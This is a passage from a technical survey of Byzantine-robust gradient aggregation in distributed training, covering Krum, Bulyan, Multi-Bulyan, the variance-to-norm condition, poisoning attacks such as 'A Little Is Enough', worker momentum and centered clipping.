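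With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and 10,000 examples per worker, the three terms are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0001, so the extra third term adds almost nothing to the median's error. With 25 examples per worker, the terms are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04, and the third is the largest.

Yin and colleagues also proved that no method can have an error rate below p/√N + 1/√(nN) for strongly convex losses in general. The second term remains even without an attack. The first is unavoidable because two normal distributions whose means differ by p standard deviations overlap so much that a share of roughly p of the workers can hide which one the honest data came from by sending suitable values. The trimmed mean attains this limit up to the omitted factors, and so does the median if each worker holds at least about as many examples as there are workers. The geometric median of means has √p in place of p in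 its rate, so its bias term is ten times as large when 1% of the workers are Byzantine.

To test the rules, Yin and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with 40 workers. They replaced every label y with 9 − y on two of the workers, which produced gradients of moderate size. Plain averaging reached 88.0% accuracy without the false labels. With them, it reached 76.8%, the median 87.2%, and the trimmed mean 86.9%.

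### Faults in single coordinates

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta also considered a wider threat model, in which a wireless link or network interface can corrupt individual numbers on their way to the server. They treat the submitted gradients as a table with one row per worker and one column per parameter. In the usual model, false values are confined to at most f rows, while in the wider model they can be anywhere as long as no column contains more than f of them.

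Krum fails in this setting because every row can contain a false value. Suppose seven workers all compute the same correct gradient of a million parameters, and a fault subtracts a large number M from the first entry of the first worker's gradient, the second entry of the second worker's, and so on. Only seven of the seven million numbers are wrong, and no column has more than one error. But Krum must output one of the seven gradients, and each has an entry wrong by M. Xie and colleagues prove that any rule that outputs one of the submitted vectors fails in this way.

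The other whole-gradient rules fail on the same example. The seven corrupted gradients are all the same distance apart, so their geometric median equals their mean, which is wrong by M/7 in each of the seven coordinates. With f = 1, MDA averages six of the gradients and is wrong by M/6 in six coordinates. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both return the correct gradient, because each coordinate has six correct values.

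In *Phocas*, Xie and colleagues tested this kind of fault by flipping four bits in one of the 20 numbers submitted for each of the first 1,000 coordinates. The trimmed mean and Phocas withstood the corruption, but Krum and Multi-Krum did not, even when set to tolerate eight Byzantine workers.

### Bulyan

The coordinate-wise rules limit the damage in each parameter, and Krum rejects gradients that are far from the rest as a whole. Bulyan, the rule that El Mhamdi and colleagues designed against the one-coordinate attack, applies both tests:

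1. *Selection.* The server runs Krum, or another (α, f)-Byzantine resilient rule, on the submitted gradients. It moves the chosen gradient to a separate set and runs the rule again on the rest, until it has selected n − 2f gradients.
2. *Coordinate check.* In each coordinate, the server finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f selected values nearest to it.

The earlier model, with a million parameters and σ = 0.01, now has seven workers, one of them Byzantine. The attacker copies the true gradient but adds 9.9 to one coordinate, whose correct value is 0.50. This shift is just below s = 10, so Krum can select the false gradient. In the altered coordinate, the five selected gradients might have the values 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 10.4. Their median is 0.51, and the three values nearest to it are 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, so Bulyan outputs their average, 0.51. Its error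 in this coordinate is 0.01, compared with 9.9 if Krum selects the false gradient.

The same reasoning applies to any attack. At most f of the selected gradients are Byzantine and at least n − 3f are honest. The honest ones are a majority, so the median in each coordinate lies within the range of the honest values, and every honest value is within that range's width of the median. The n − 4f values nearest the median are therefore also within that distance, even if some are Byzantine, so their average differs from the median by at most the same width. This is typically a few times σ, or s/√d, whereas under Krum alone the attacker could shift a single coordinate by about s.

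Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3 workers to meet the requirements of both its stages. The coordinate check needs at least 2f + 1 selected gradients, so that honest ones are in the majority even if all f Byzantine gradients are selected. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 gradients each time it runs, and each selection removes one, so it can make at most n − 2f − 2 valid selections. This is at least 2f + 1 exactly when n ≥ 4f + 3. With 19 workers, Krum can tolerate eight Byzantine workers but Bulyan only four.

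The original version makes two more selections than this count allows, so its last two runs of Krum have only 2f + 2 and 2f + 1 gradients. The coordinate check still works because it depends only on how many of the selected gradients may be false. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2020) defines Bulyan with n − 2f − 2 selections and an average of the n − 4f − 2 values nearest the median. With seven workers and f = 1, that average includes only the median.

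When El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan against the attack that had worked on the earlier rules, training converged as if the server had used only honest gradients. Bulyan needed a larger batch on each worker, which fits the theory, since it still requires a low VN ratio. The attack concentrates its error in a few coordinates, which Bulyan's second stage is designed to stop.

An attacker can instead spread the error across all d coordinates. A shift of about s/√d in each has a total length of about s, so Bulyan's bound on each coordinate allows a total error of the same order as Krum's. "A Little Is Enough" describes an attack that shifts many coordinates slightly and reports that it also works against Bulyan.

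### Multi-Bulyan

Bulyan discards much of the honest workers' computation. With 11 workers and f = 2, the 2020 version selects five gradients and outputs their median in each coordinate. If the gradients' noise is independent and normal, the output's standard deviation is about 54% of a single gradient's, compared with about 30% for the mean of all 11. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed Multi-Bulyan to recover some of this loss in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (2019).

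Multi-Bulyan runs Multi-Krum n − 2f − 2 times. Each run returns the lowest-scoring gradient and the average of several low-scoring gradients. The server removes the lowest-scoring gradient from the list before the next run. In each coordinate, the server takes the median of the lowest-scoring gradients from all the runs, then averages the n − 4f − 2 values closest to this median among the runs' averages. With 11 workers and f = 2, the first run averages seven gradients and the fifth and last averages three. Since n − 4f − 2 = 1 in this case, each coordinate of the output comes from a single run's average, which combines between three and seven gradients.

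El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two figures for Multi-Bulyan's training speed relative to plain averaging when there is no attack. Their abstract gives (n − f)/n, and their theorem gives (n − 2f − 2)/n. For 11 workers and f = 2, these are 0.82 and 0.45. The theorem's figure assumes that Multi-Bulyan reduces noise as much as averaging n − 2f − 2 independent gradients, and that SGD's error is inversely proportional to the number averaged. AGGREGATHOR used the square root of the corresponding ratio for Multi-Krum, so these figures depend on which convergence rate applies. Both ratios approach 1 when f is very small compared with n.

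Server time grows in proportion to n²d, as for Krum, because the server calculates the distances once and reuses them in later runs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues timed Multi-Bulyan on a graphics processor against the median function in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Multi-Bulyan was faster with up to nine workers for 100,000 parameters, 13 for a million, and 15 for ten million. The median needs fewer operations in theory, so this advantage comes from how well each implementation uses the processor. The researchers could not test Multi-Bulyan with 24 or more workers because the processor ran out of fast shared memory.

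They also trained a network with 431,080 parameters on Fashion-MNIST, using 11 workers, f = 2 and batches of 5 to 50 examples. Multi-Krum and Multi-Bulyan came close to the accuracy of plain averaging, while the median was noticeably worse. In the AGGREGATHOR experiment, with batches of 250, the median needed no more updates than averaging, so its disadvantage may matter mainly when batches are small. The Fashion-MNIST test included no attack, so it is evidence about efficiency, not robustness.

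El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the "a little is enough" attack succeeds after the model has converged, when the true gradient is too small for the VN condition to hold. Engineers normally stop training before then, once accuracy on held-out data begins to fall. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but the theorem protects a real training run only if the condition holds during the earlier rounds.

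### Outputs that no worker proposed

Krum always outputs a gradient that some worker sent, but a coordinate-wise rule can combine entries from different workers into a vector that resembles none of theirs. Suppose there are three workers, all honest, and they send (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3). Their mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and each of the three gradients makes an acute angle with it. The coordinate-wise median is (−1, −1, −1), which points in the opposite direction to the mean. The geometric median equals the mean, because the three gradients form an equilateral triangle.

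The VN ratio of these gradients is about 5.7, far too high for any guarantee to apply, but the example shows that the coordinate-wise median depends on the choice of axes. Rotating all the gradients by the same angle can change the median's length and its direction relative to the gradients, whereas the geometric median rotates with them.

The median can also ignore a parameter that matters for only a few examples. If such examples appear in one batch in five, most workers usually send zero for that parameter, so the median is usually zero. The model learns little from these examples even if every worker is honest. The trimmed mean has the same problem when the few non-zero values are among those it cuts, and Meamed has it when they are among the f values farthest from zero.

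The number of parameters, d, also affects the error bounds. Xie and colleagues' bounds for their coordinate-wise rules are multiples of s², which equals dσ² if each coordinate has the same noise σ. The bounds then grow in proportion to d, although Xie and colleagues describe the rules as unaffected by the curse of dimensionality.

The rates of Yin and colleagues have a similar limitation once the omitted factors are restored. The median's bias term is multiplied by the standard deviation of a single data point's whole gradient, which grows as √d in their linear regression example. Their bound for the trimmed mean is multiplied by d. The corresponding term in their lower bound doesn't grow with d, so the two rules are close to optimal in the amount of data and the share of Byzantine workers, but not necessarily in the number of parameters. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the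 best possible dependence on d as an open problem.

The median's theorem also requires p + √(d log(…)/((1 − p)n)) to be less than 1/2, where the logarithm depends on the amount of data and the smoothness of the loss. Even if the logarithm is only 1, there must be more than four workers per parameter. No practical neural network meets this requirement, so the evidence for the median on such models comes from experiments and from the VN condition. The trimmed mean's theorem has no such requirement, but its factor of d makes the bound very loose for large models.

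More elaborate methods can achieve better error rates in high dimensions. However, in 2022, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* left open whether a simple, practical protocol can combine an optimal rate with computation that grows linearly, and whether it can also tolerate a high share of Byzantine workers.

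## How strict the condition is, and whether real training meets it

All the statistically robust rules need the honest gradients to vary little relative to the norm of the true gradient, but some tolerate much more variation than others. Guerraoui and colleagues list the tolerance constants k(n, f) of seven rules. The table gives their values for 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the most that Bulyan allows for that many workers.

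| Rule | k(n, f) | k for n = 51, f = 12 | Approximate batch size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | (n − f)/(√8 f) | 1.15 | 76 |
| Trimmed mean | (n − 2f)/√(2(f + 1)(n − f)) | 0.85 | 140 |
| Phocas (corrected) | 1/√(4 + 12(f + 1)(n − f)/(n − 2f)²) | 0.28 | 1,235 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1/√(n − f) | 0.16 | 3,900 |
| Meamed | 1/√(10(n − f)) | 0.051 | 39,000 |
| Krum and Bulyan | 1/√(2[n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2)]) | 0.043 | 55,000 |

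The batch sizes are calculated from the constants and do not appear in the paper. They assume a VN ratio of 10 for a single example, meaning that the noise in its gradient has ten times the norm of the true gradient. With b examples per batch, the ratio is 10/√b, which equals k when b = (10/k)², so halving k quadruples the required batch size.

MDA's requirement of 76 examples is ordinary, but Krum would require each of the 51 workers to process, in every round, nearly as many examples as the 60,000 images in the MNIST training set.

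The constants also respond differently to the size of the system. If the number of workers doubles to 102 and the number of Byzantine workers to 24, MDA's batch stays at 76 examples because its constant depends only on the share f/n. The median's batch doubles to 7,800, and Krum's grows to about 193,000. If the system instead keeps 51 workers but must tolerate 24 Byzantine ones, MDA needs about 630 examples per batch, the trimmed mean 15,000 and Krum 3.1 million.

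The median's formula is valid, but k rises with f, which makes the condition stricter than necessary when f is small. A guarantee against 25 Byzantine workers also covers 12, because the other 13 may behave honestly and the median is computed the same way for any f. An engineer who expects 12 can therefore use the constant for 25, which is 0.20, and needs batches of 2,600 instead of 3,900.

### An error in the constant for Phocas

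The formula for Phocas in the table is not the one that Guerraoui and colleagues print. Theirs is

k(n, f) = √(4 + (n − 2f)²/(12(f + 1)(n − f))),

which gives 2.03 for 51 workers and f = 12. That is well above MDA's 1.15, although the same paper describes MDA's constant as the largest of all the rules it presents. The contradiction is also present in the paper's own experiments, which use 11 workers, five of them Byzantine. There the printed formula gives 2.0 for Phocas and MDA's formula gives 0.42.

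Xie and colleagues' original bound for Phocas, when the server cuts f values at each end, is E‖F − g‖² ≤ As², where A = 4 + 12(f + 1)(n − f)/(n − 2f)². The expected output therefore lies within √A·s of the true gradient, so k is 1/√A. With 51 workers and f = 12, A is 12.3 and k is 0.28.

The error most likely came from inverting A incorrectly. For the trimmed mean, A is a single fraction, so inverting it gives the right answer, but for Phocas, A is 4 plus a fraction, and the printed formula inverts only the fraction. As a result, the printed constant never falls below 2, even when almost half the workers are Byzantine. An engineer who relied on it at n = 51 and f = 12 would choose batches of about 25 examples, roughly a fiftieth of what the proof requires.

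### How much of the strictness comes from the proofs

A tolerance constant describes the best bound that someone has proved for a rule, and a different proof can change it considerably. The bounds from the earlier sections give these values for the same 51 workers:

| Rule and assumption | k | Approximate batch size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median, any noise | 0.35 | 835 |
| Krum, alternative bound, any noise | 0.34 | 880 |
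| MDA, any noise | 0.18 | 2,950 |
| Coordinate-wise median, normal noise | 2.5 | 16 |

Under the alternative bound, Krum is about eight times as tolerant as under the published one. MDA becomes less tolerant, because its published constant assumes noise spread evenly over very many coordinates. Without that assumption, MDA drops from the most tolerant of these rules to just above the median's published constant, and the trimmed mean becomes the most tolerant.

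The last row shows how much the shape of the noise matters. Twelve Byzantine workers can pull the median of 51 values no lower than the 14th lowest of the 39 honest values. If the honest values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that value lies on average 0.39σ below their mean. The whole output is then off by at most 0.39s, so the direction condition holds up to a VN ratio of about 2.5. The published constant is 16 times smaller because it must also cover the worst-case distributions, including ones with rare but very large values.

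Real gradients are not exactly normal, so this figure is not a guarantee. But it means a training run can fail the published condition by a wide margin and still be safe from any attack on the direction of its average update.

### What the ratio was in actual runs

In 2020, El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the ratio throughout training under attack. They trained a small network on MNIST with 51 workers and 83 examples per batch, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and 50 examples per batch. Either about a quarter or about half of the workers were Byzantine. The server used the median, Bulyan or the form of Multi-Krum that averages n − f − 2 gradients. They also varied the attack, the learning rate and the use of momentum, for a total of 80 combinations, and ran each one five times.

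In 394 of these 400 runs, the honest gradients never met Krum's condition. The other six runs were all on CIFAR-10, and none met Krum's or the median's condition in more than four of 3,000 steps. The variance-to-norm ratio was often 10 to 100 times too high.

That last figure refers to a ratio that El-Mhamdi and colleagues define as the variance divided by the squared norm. The VN ratio used here is the square root of theirs, so it was too high by a factor of about 3 to 10. Variance falls in proportion to 1/b, where b is the batch size, so correcting a squared ratio that is 10 to 100 times too high requires batches 10 to 100 times as large, or between 830 and 8,300 examples for the MNIST workers.

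Part of the shortfall again comes from the proof. With 51 workers and f = 12, the alternative bound for Krum raises the permitted squared ratio about 60-fold. A run whose squared ratio is 10 times the published limit would therefore satisfy the new limit, but one at 100 times would still exceed it.

*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* approaches the question from the side of the batch size. Its experiment estimated the ratio over the first 100 steps of training an image classifier, for several batch sizes up to 256, and compared the averages with the limits for MDA and Multi-Krum:

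| Rule | One Byzantine worker | Five Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|
| MDA | Condition met with batches of 32 | Not met even with batches of 256 |
| Multi-Krum | Not met even with batches of 256 | Not met even with batches of 256 |

The limit for Multi-Krum was 0.08 with 18 workers, five of them Byzantine. For MDA, the paper uses (n − f)/(2f), which is more lenient than Guerraoui and colleagues' constant by a factor of √2, so the cases that failed with five Byzantine workers would also fail under the stricter constant.

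These results allow a rough estimate of the variance-to-norm ratio for a single example. With 18 to 20 workers, MDA's limit on the ratio is at most 9.5 for one Byzantine worker and at least 1.3 for five. If the ratio was below 9.5 with batches of 32 and above 1.3 with batches of 256, it was between 20 and 55 for one example. The value of 10 assumed in the first table is therefore optimistic. With a ratio between 20 and 55, at n = 51 and f = 12, MDA would need 300 to 2,300 examples per batch and Krum would need 220,000 to 1.7 million.

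Using the first 100 steps also favours the rules, because the true gradient is usually largest early in training. In both experiments the condition failed from the beginning, at least for Krum, Bulyan and the median, which counts against the argument that it fails only after the model has converged.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that their models, data and batch sizes closely match those in the papers that introduced the two attacks they used, so the condition probably failed in those experiments too. The designers of one attack had already reached the same conclusion with a different experiment. This evidence dates from 2019 and 2020 and concerns small image classifiers. The ratio depends on the model, the data and the stage of training, so these measurements do not apply to large language models, which also use far larger batches.

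### "A Little Is Enough": a shift inside the honest spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg published this attack in 2019. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it, every Byzantine worker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values in each coordinate and sends μ − zσ, usually with z = 1.5. About 7% of normally distributed values fall below μ − 1.5σ, so no false value looks unusual.

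The effect on the median is clearest when nearly half the workers are Byzantine. With 51 workers and f = 24, the median is the 26th lowest value. On average, ordinary noise puts about two of the 27 honest values below μ − 1.5σ, and the 24 false values come next. The attackers need only two honest values below theirs to control the median. With fewer, the median is usually an honest value just above the false ones.

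Krum measures distance, and the shift has a total length of 1.5s. By the earlier estimate for identical false gradients, Krum with 51 workers selects shifts of up to 4.9s when f = 24, but only up to 1.4s when f = 12. The second limit is slightly below 1.5s, so Krum should select honest gradients when f = 12, but the attack still reduced accuracy. The estimate assumes that all honest gradients are equally noisy, whereas real batches differ, and the false gradients probably ranked above the noisiest honest ones. If all twelve false gradients enter Multi-Krum's average of 37, they shift each coordinate by 12 × 1.5σ/37, or about 0.5σ.

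The attack subtracts a multiple of σ from every coordinate, whatever the sign of the true gradient there, so it slows some parameters down and speeds others up. It does harm because it shifts the update in the same direction every round, while honest noise averages out. Training stalls where the true gradient equals the shift, since the expected update is then zero, and this happens earlier when the honest gradients are noisier. For a shift of 0.5σ in each coordinate, training stalls when the norm of the true gradient is half that of the noise, which is a VN ratio of 2.

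### "Fall of Empires": a shrunken or reversed mean

In the 2019 "Fall of Empires" attack, every Byzantine worker sends (1 − ε) times the honest mean. When ε is between 0 and 1, this vector is shorter than the mean but points the same way. When ε = 1.1, the value El-Mhamdi and colleagues used in their experiments, it is −0.1 times the mean, a short vector that would turn a descent step into an ascent step.

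By the earlier distance argument, this vector is closer to every honest gradient than the honest gradients are to each other whenever the VN ratio exceeds 1.1. Because the false vectors are also identical, the ratio only has to exceed about 0.33 for Krum to accept them with 25 workers and f = 11.

Coordinate-wise rules have a similar weakness. In a coordinate where the noise is much larger than the mean, about half of the 14 honest values lie below −0.1μ and half above it, with the 11 false values packed together between the two halves. The median of the 25 values is the 13th, which is almost always one of the false ones.

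This attack is much weaker when there are fewer Byzantine workers. With 25 workers and f = 11, Multi-Krum averages 12 gradients. If 11 are false and one is honest, the expected output is (1 − 1.1)g/12, or about −0.008g, and the model barely moves. With f = 5, the rule averages 18 gradients, of which at most five are false. The expected output is then at least 0.69g, so training only slows down. In "A Little Is Enough", by contrast, the shift is proportional to the noise, and it can exceed the true gradient even when the rule selects few false vectors.

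The accuracies that the two sets of experiments report fit this pattern. The highest accuracy each rule reached was approximately:

| Attack | Data and workers | Rule | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | MNIST, 12 of 51 Byzantine | Multi-Krum, median and Bulyan | 80%, about 15 points below training without an attack |
| A Little Is Enough | CIFAR-10, 5 of 25 Byzantine | Multi-Krum | 20% |
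| A Little Is Enough | Image classifier, 8 of 20 Byzantine | MDA | 40%, compared with 67% without an attack |
| Fall of Empires | CIFAR-10, 11 of 25 Byzantine | Multi-Krum | 10% |
| Fall of Empires | CIFAR-10, 11 of 25 Byzantine | Median | 20% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would achieve 10%. "Fall of Empires" had almost no effect on the same model with only five Byzantine workers. The MDA result comes from *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, which attributes the loss to the unmet condition. The paper also found that "A Little Is Enough" did clear damage only when more than a fifth of the workers were Byzantine.

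On MNIST, Bulyan did no better than Krum or the median against the "A Little Is Enough" attack, whose gradients contain no extreme values for Bulyan's coordinate check to remove.

### Larger batches on a fixed budget

A larger batch reduces the noise without changing the rule, and this helps in experiments. Guerraoui and colleagues trained a model with only 69 parameters to recognise phishing websites, using MDA with 11 workers, five of them Byzantine. Batches of 10 were enough when there were no attackers, but not when there were. With batches of 50, the model reached its minimum loss within 100 steps under both attacks tested. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* also reports that larger batches made MDA more robust to "A Little Is Enough".

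But larger batches require more computation per update, so a fixed total allows fewer updates. Suppose each worker can compute 250,000 example gradients, about as many as 3,000 rounds with batches of 83 require. At the batch sizes in the first table, the server could make about 3,300 updates with MDA, 200 with Phocas, 64 with the median and four with Krum. A model learns very little in four updates, so protecting the run by satisfying Krum's published condition would be pointless.

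Yang, Shi and Li (2024), in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, look for the best compromise instead of a minimum batch. They start from a convergence bound that does not require the VN condition. It supposes only that the rule's squared error is at most c(f/n) times the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, for some constant c. Two parts of the bound depend on the batch size when the total computation is fixed. The error that attackers cause falls as b grows, while the error from making too few updates rises in proportion to b. The bound is smallest at

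b* = [3cp(1 + cf)s₁⁴C / (16L²F₀²n²(1 − p))]^(1/3).

Here p = f/n is the share of Byzantine workers, s₁ is the standard deviation of a single example's gradient, and C is the total number of example gradients that honest workers compute. L measures how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and F₀ is an upper bound on the gap between the initial loss and the minimum loss.

The optimal batch size b* grows with the share of Byzantine workers. With eight workers, going from one Byzantine worker to three multiplies b* by 1.6 to 2.3, depending on c. It also grows slowly with the computation budget, so eight times the budget doubles b* and allows four times as many updates. A fixed threshold like Krum's requires the same batch size whatever the budget, so it doesn't account for the trade-off between batch size and number of updates.

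The formula gives a batch size of zero when there are no Byzantine workers. Yang and colleagues warn against reading this as advice, because tiny batches waste communication and leave processors idle. They also point out that b* minimises an upper bound on the error, and a smaller bound does not guarantee a more accurate model.

Their experiments point the same way. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with eight workers under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, using batch sizes from 32 to 1,024. Earlier studies usually used 32 or 50. Larger batches significantly raised accuracy and shortened training time. Since large batches mean fewer steps, Yang and colleagues propose a variant in which the server rescales its aggregated vector to a fixed length before every update. In the bound for this variant, the best batch size still grows with the share of Byzantine workers but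 no longer depends on the total budget.

### Training outside the guarantee

When the ratio exceeds k, the proof of resilience no longer applies, but training will not necessarily fail. For Krum with 25 workers and f = 11, the published k is 0.017, and the alternative bound raises it to about 0.12. The "Fall of Empires" attack succeeds only when the ratio exceeds about 0.33. Between 0.12 and 0.33, resilience is unproven, and although this attack fails, a better one might succeed.

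Almost none of the 400 runs met the condition for even one step, yet some models trained almost normally under the "Fall of Empires" attack while others never did better than random guessing. The MNIST models lost about 15 points of accuracy but still classified four out of five images correctly. An engineer could not have predicted which of these results to expect from the condition's failure alone.

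The ratio itself is more informative than the threshold. El-Mhamdi and colleagues lowered the ratio without larger batches by having each worker combine its new gradient with its earlier ones. They found that this restored much of the lost accuracy, even though the ratio almost always remained above the threshold.

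## Using past gradients: worker momentum and server-side histories

Having each worker send a sum of old and new gradients lowers the VN ratio. A more basic reason to use past gradients is that no rule can reach the minimum under attack if it treats the workers as interchangeable in every round, as Karimireddy and colleagues proved. A bias too small to distinguish from one round's noise adds up over many rounds, and such a rule cannot trace it to particular workers.

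### A limit on rules without memory

The theorem covers every method whose result stays the same when someone shuffles the gradients among the workers, separately in each round. Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median are all of this type. The proof constructs two training problems that such a method cannot tell apart. Here they are with 240 workers, up to 40 of them Byzantine, and a single parameter w:

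- *Problem A.* Every worker is honest. Each gradient is w − 6 with probability 1/36 and w otherwise. The true gradient is therefore w − 1/6, and the loss is smallest at w = 1/6.
- *Problem B.* The loss is smallest at w = 0, and every honest gradient is exactly w. In each round, the attacker draws a random number that follows the same distribution as the number of low gradients in problem A, and makes that many Byzantine workers send w − 6.

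In a typical round of either problem, about seven workers send w − 6 and the rest send w. The server receives the same numbers with the same probabilities, so an interchangeable method gives the same answer to both problems unless the attacker draws a number above 40, which is very unlikely. The two minima are 1/6 apart, so any answer is at least 1/12 away from one of them, however long training runs.

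In general, let p = f/n be the share of Byzantine workers, s the largest standard deviation of an honest gradient, and aw²/2 the loss in problem B. The low gradients then have probability p/6, and the minima are s√(p/6)/a apart. In at least one of the two problems, the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant times ps²/a. The error grows as the loss gets flatter, because a small bias then moves the minimum farther.

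The formal statement requires f to be at least 4(1 + log T) for a run of T rounds, so that the attacker rarely runs out of Byzantine workers. Forty are enough for about 8,100 rounds, but the experiments described so far used far fewer. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to them, although the same kind of attack worked there.

The construction also shows that, without memory, some basin like the one in which the earlier proofs fail is unavoidable.

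A server that records what each worker sends can tell problem A from problem B. Over 1,000 rounds of problem A, each worker sends the low value about 28 times. In problem B, the 40 Byzantine workers each send it about 167 times on average, and the other 200 workers never send it.

### Momentum at the server and at the workers

Engineers commonly train with *momentum*, which replaces the latest gradient with a decaying sum of all gradients so far. A coefficient μ between 0 and 1, often 0.9, sets how quickly old gradients lose weight. In distributed training, either side can compute the sum:

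- *Server momentum:* the server aggregates first and then adds up the results, Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + F(g₁, …, gₙ).
- *Worker momentum:* each worker adds up its own gradients, mᵢ,ₜ = μmᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + gᵢ,ₜ, and the server applies F to these sums.

If F is the mean, the two are identical, because the mean of several sums is the sum of the means. Robust rules are not linear, so for them the order matters. Suppose three honest workers send these values for a parameter that only a few training examples affect:

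| Round | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With server momentum, the server adds up three medians of zero, so the parameter does not change. With worker momentum and μ = 0.9, the workers' sums after round 3 are 2.43, 2.7 and 3, and their median is 2.7. Plain averaging with momentum would give 2.71.

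The lower bound also applies to server momentum. Shuffling the gradients among workers in each round doesn't change the aggregates, so it doesn't change their sum either. The bound doesn't apply to worker momentum, because shuffling the gradients would mix different workers' sums. Worker momentum requires no extra messages, only memory for one more vector of d numbers on each worker. Byzantine workers can ignore the instruction to use momentum, but they could already send anything.

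### How momentum changes the VN ratio

El-Mhamdi and colleagues proposed worker momentum because it lowers the VN ratio, even though it increases the variance. To see how, let hᵤ be the true gradient in round u and sᵤ the standard deviation of an honest gradient in that round. An honest worker's sum in round t has two parts:

- *Noise.* Errors from different rounds are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to Σᵤ μ^(2(t−u)) sᵤ².
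- *Signal.* The true gradients add up as vectors, to Σᵤ μ^(t−u) hᵤ.

Suppose that the true gradient h and the standard deviation s stay constant. The variance approaches s²/(1 − μ²) and the length of the signal approaches ‖h‖/(1 − μ). Dividing the variance by the squared length gives

new squared ratio = (1 − μ)/(1 + μ) × s²/‖h‖².

With μ = 0.9, momentum multiplies the variance by 5.3 and the squared norm of the signal by 100, so the squared VN ratio falls by a factor of 19 and the VN ratio by a factor of about 4.4. Without momentum, the same reduction would require batches 19 times as large. With μ = 0.99, the squared ratio would fall by a factor of 199.

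The gain takes time to build up. With μ = 0.9, the squared ratio is about 1/5 of its value without momentum after five rounds, 1/9 after ten and 1/15 after 20. El-Mhamdi and colleagues often measured squared ratios 10 to 100 times above the permitted limit, so even the full 19-fold reduction would not always be enough.

A lower ratio also weakens subtle attacks. The shift in "A Little Is Enough" is a multiple of the honest spread, which momentum shrinks relative to the signal. In the earlier example, where the attack shifts the output by half a standard deviation in each coordinate, training stalls once the VN ratio reaches 2. If the attackers shift the momentum sums by the same multiple of the sums' spread, and the true gradient changes slowly, training with μ = 0.9 should continue until the ratio for a single gradient reaches about 8.7.

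Momentum does not restore the original guarantee, however. If the workers' sums meet the VN condition, the server's output is close to the weighted sum of past true gradients. The convergence theorem of Blanchard and colleagues requires the output to be close to the current true gradient, which may point in a different direction from that sum if the model has moved far.

### When curvature reverses the gain

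The calculation above assumed that successive true gradients agree. In general, the squared length of the signal is

Σᵤ μ^(2(t−u)) (‖hᵤ‖² + Cᵤ), where Cᵤ = 2 Σ_(v<u) μ^(u−v) ⟨hᵤ, hᵥ⟩.

The curvature term Cᵤ compares the true gradient in round u with all the earlier ones. If they point in similar directions, the term is positive and the ratio falls. For a constant gradient and μ = 0.9, the term approaches 18‖h‖², which gives the factor of 19. If every gradient is perpendicular to the earlier ones, the term is zero, so the signal and the noise grow at the same rate and momentum brings no benefit.

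The term is negative if the gradients keep reversing. If the true gradient alternates between h and −h, the length of the signal approaches ‖h‖/(1 + μ), and the squared ratio approaches (1 + μ)/(1 − μ) times its value without momentum. With μ = 0.9, this is a 19-fold increase, compared with a 19-fold decrease when the true gradient is constant.

Such reversals occur when the model overshoots from one side of a narrow valley to the other, or circles around a minimum. A smaller learning rate makes them less likely, because the true gradient of an L-smooth loss changes little over a short step.

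El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021) tested how often momentum helps in practice in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, the conference version of the work. They used 736 training configurations with six defences and the two attacks from the earlier measurements, and ran each configuration five times, for 3,680 runs in all. Where an attack lowered the highest accuracy by at least 20% compared with training without an attack, worker momentum consistently raised it again. In more than 60% of those cases, it recovered at least 20%.

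With this many runs, the result is unlikely to be luck. But in up to 40% of the serious cases, momentum recovered less than 20%, so it often reduced the damage without removing it. Both attacks also predate the defence, and the threat model allows an attacker who knows that workers use momentum to design a new attack around it.

### Centered clipping

Momentum reduces the noise in the vectors workers send, but the server still needs a rule for combining them. Karimireddy and colleagues found that the usual rules can fail even when every worker is honest, because they favour vectors in the middle of the distribution. They trained a digit classifier on an altered version of MNIST in which each class was half as common as the one before. With 16 honest workers and one example per batch, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median reached only 75% accuracy, the share of the two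 most common classes, because these rules discarded the gradients for the other eight digits as outliers.

*Centered clipping*, the rule that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed instead, keeps every worker's vector but limits its pull. Let v be the server's output from the previous round and τ a distance called the *clipping radius*. The server computes

v_new = v + (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖).

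The server leaves a worker's vector unchanged if it lies within τ of v, and otherwise moves it towards v until it is exactly τ away. The f Byzantine workers therefore contribute at most fτ/n to the change in the output, whatever they send. The computation takes time proportional to nd, and the server can repeat it, using v_new in place of v.

A larger radius gives Byzantine workers more influence over the output. In the seven-worker example, if the previous output was 0.9 and both Byzantine workers send −10, the new output is 0.81 with τ = 0.5 and −0.47 with τ = 5. With any radius above 10.9, the rule becomes the plain mean, −2.16. A very small radius makes the rule slow to recover from a bad previous output. If that output were −5 and τ were 0.1, the honest majority would raise it by only 0.04 per round and would need more than 100 rounds to correct it.

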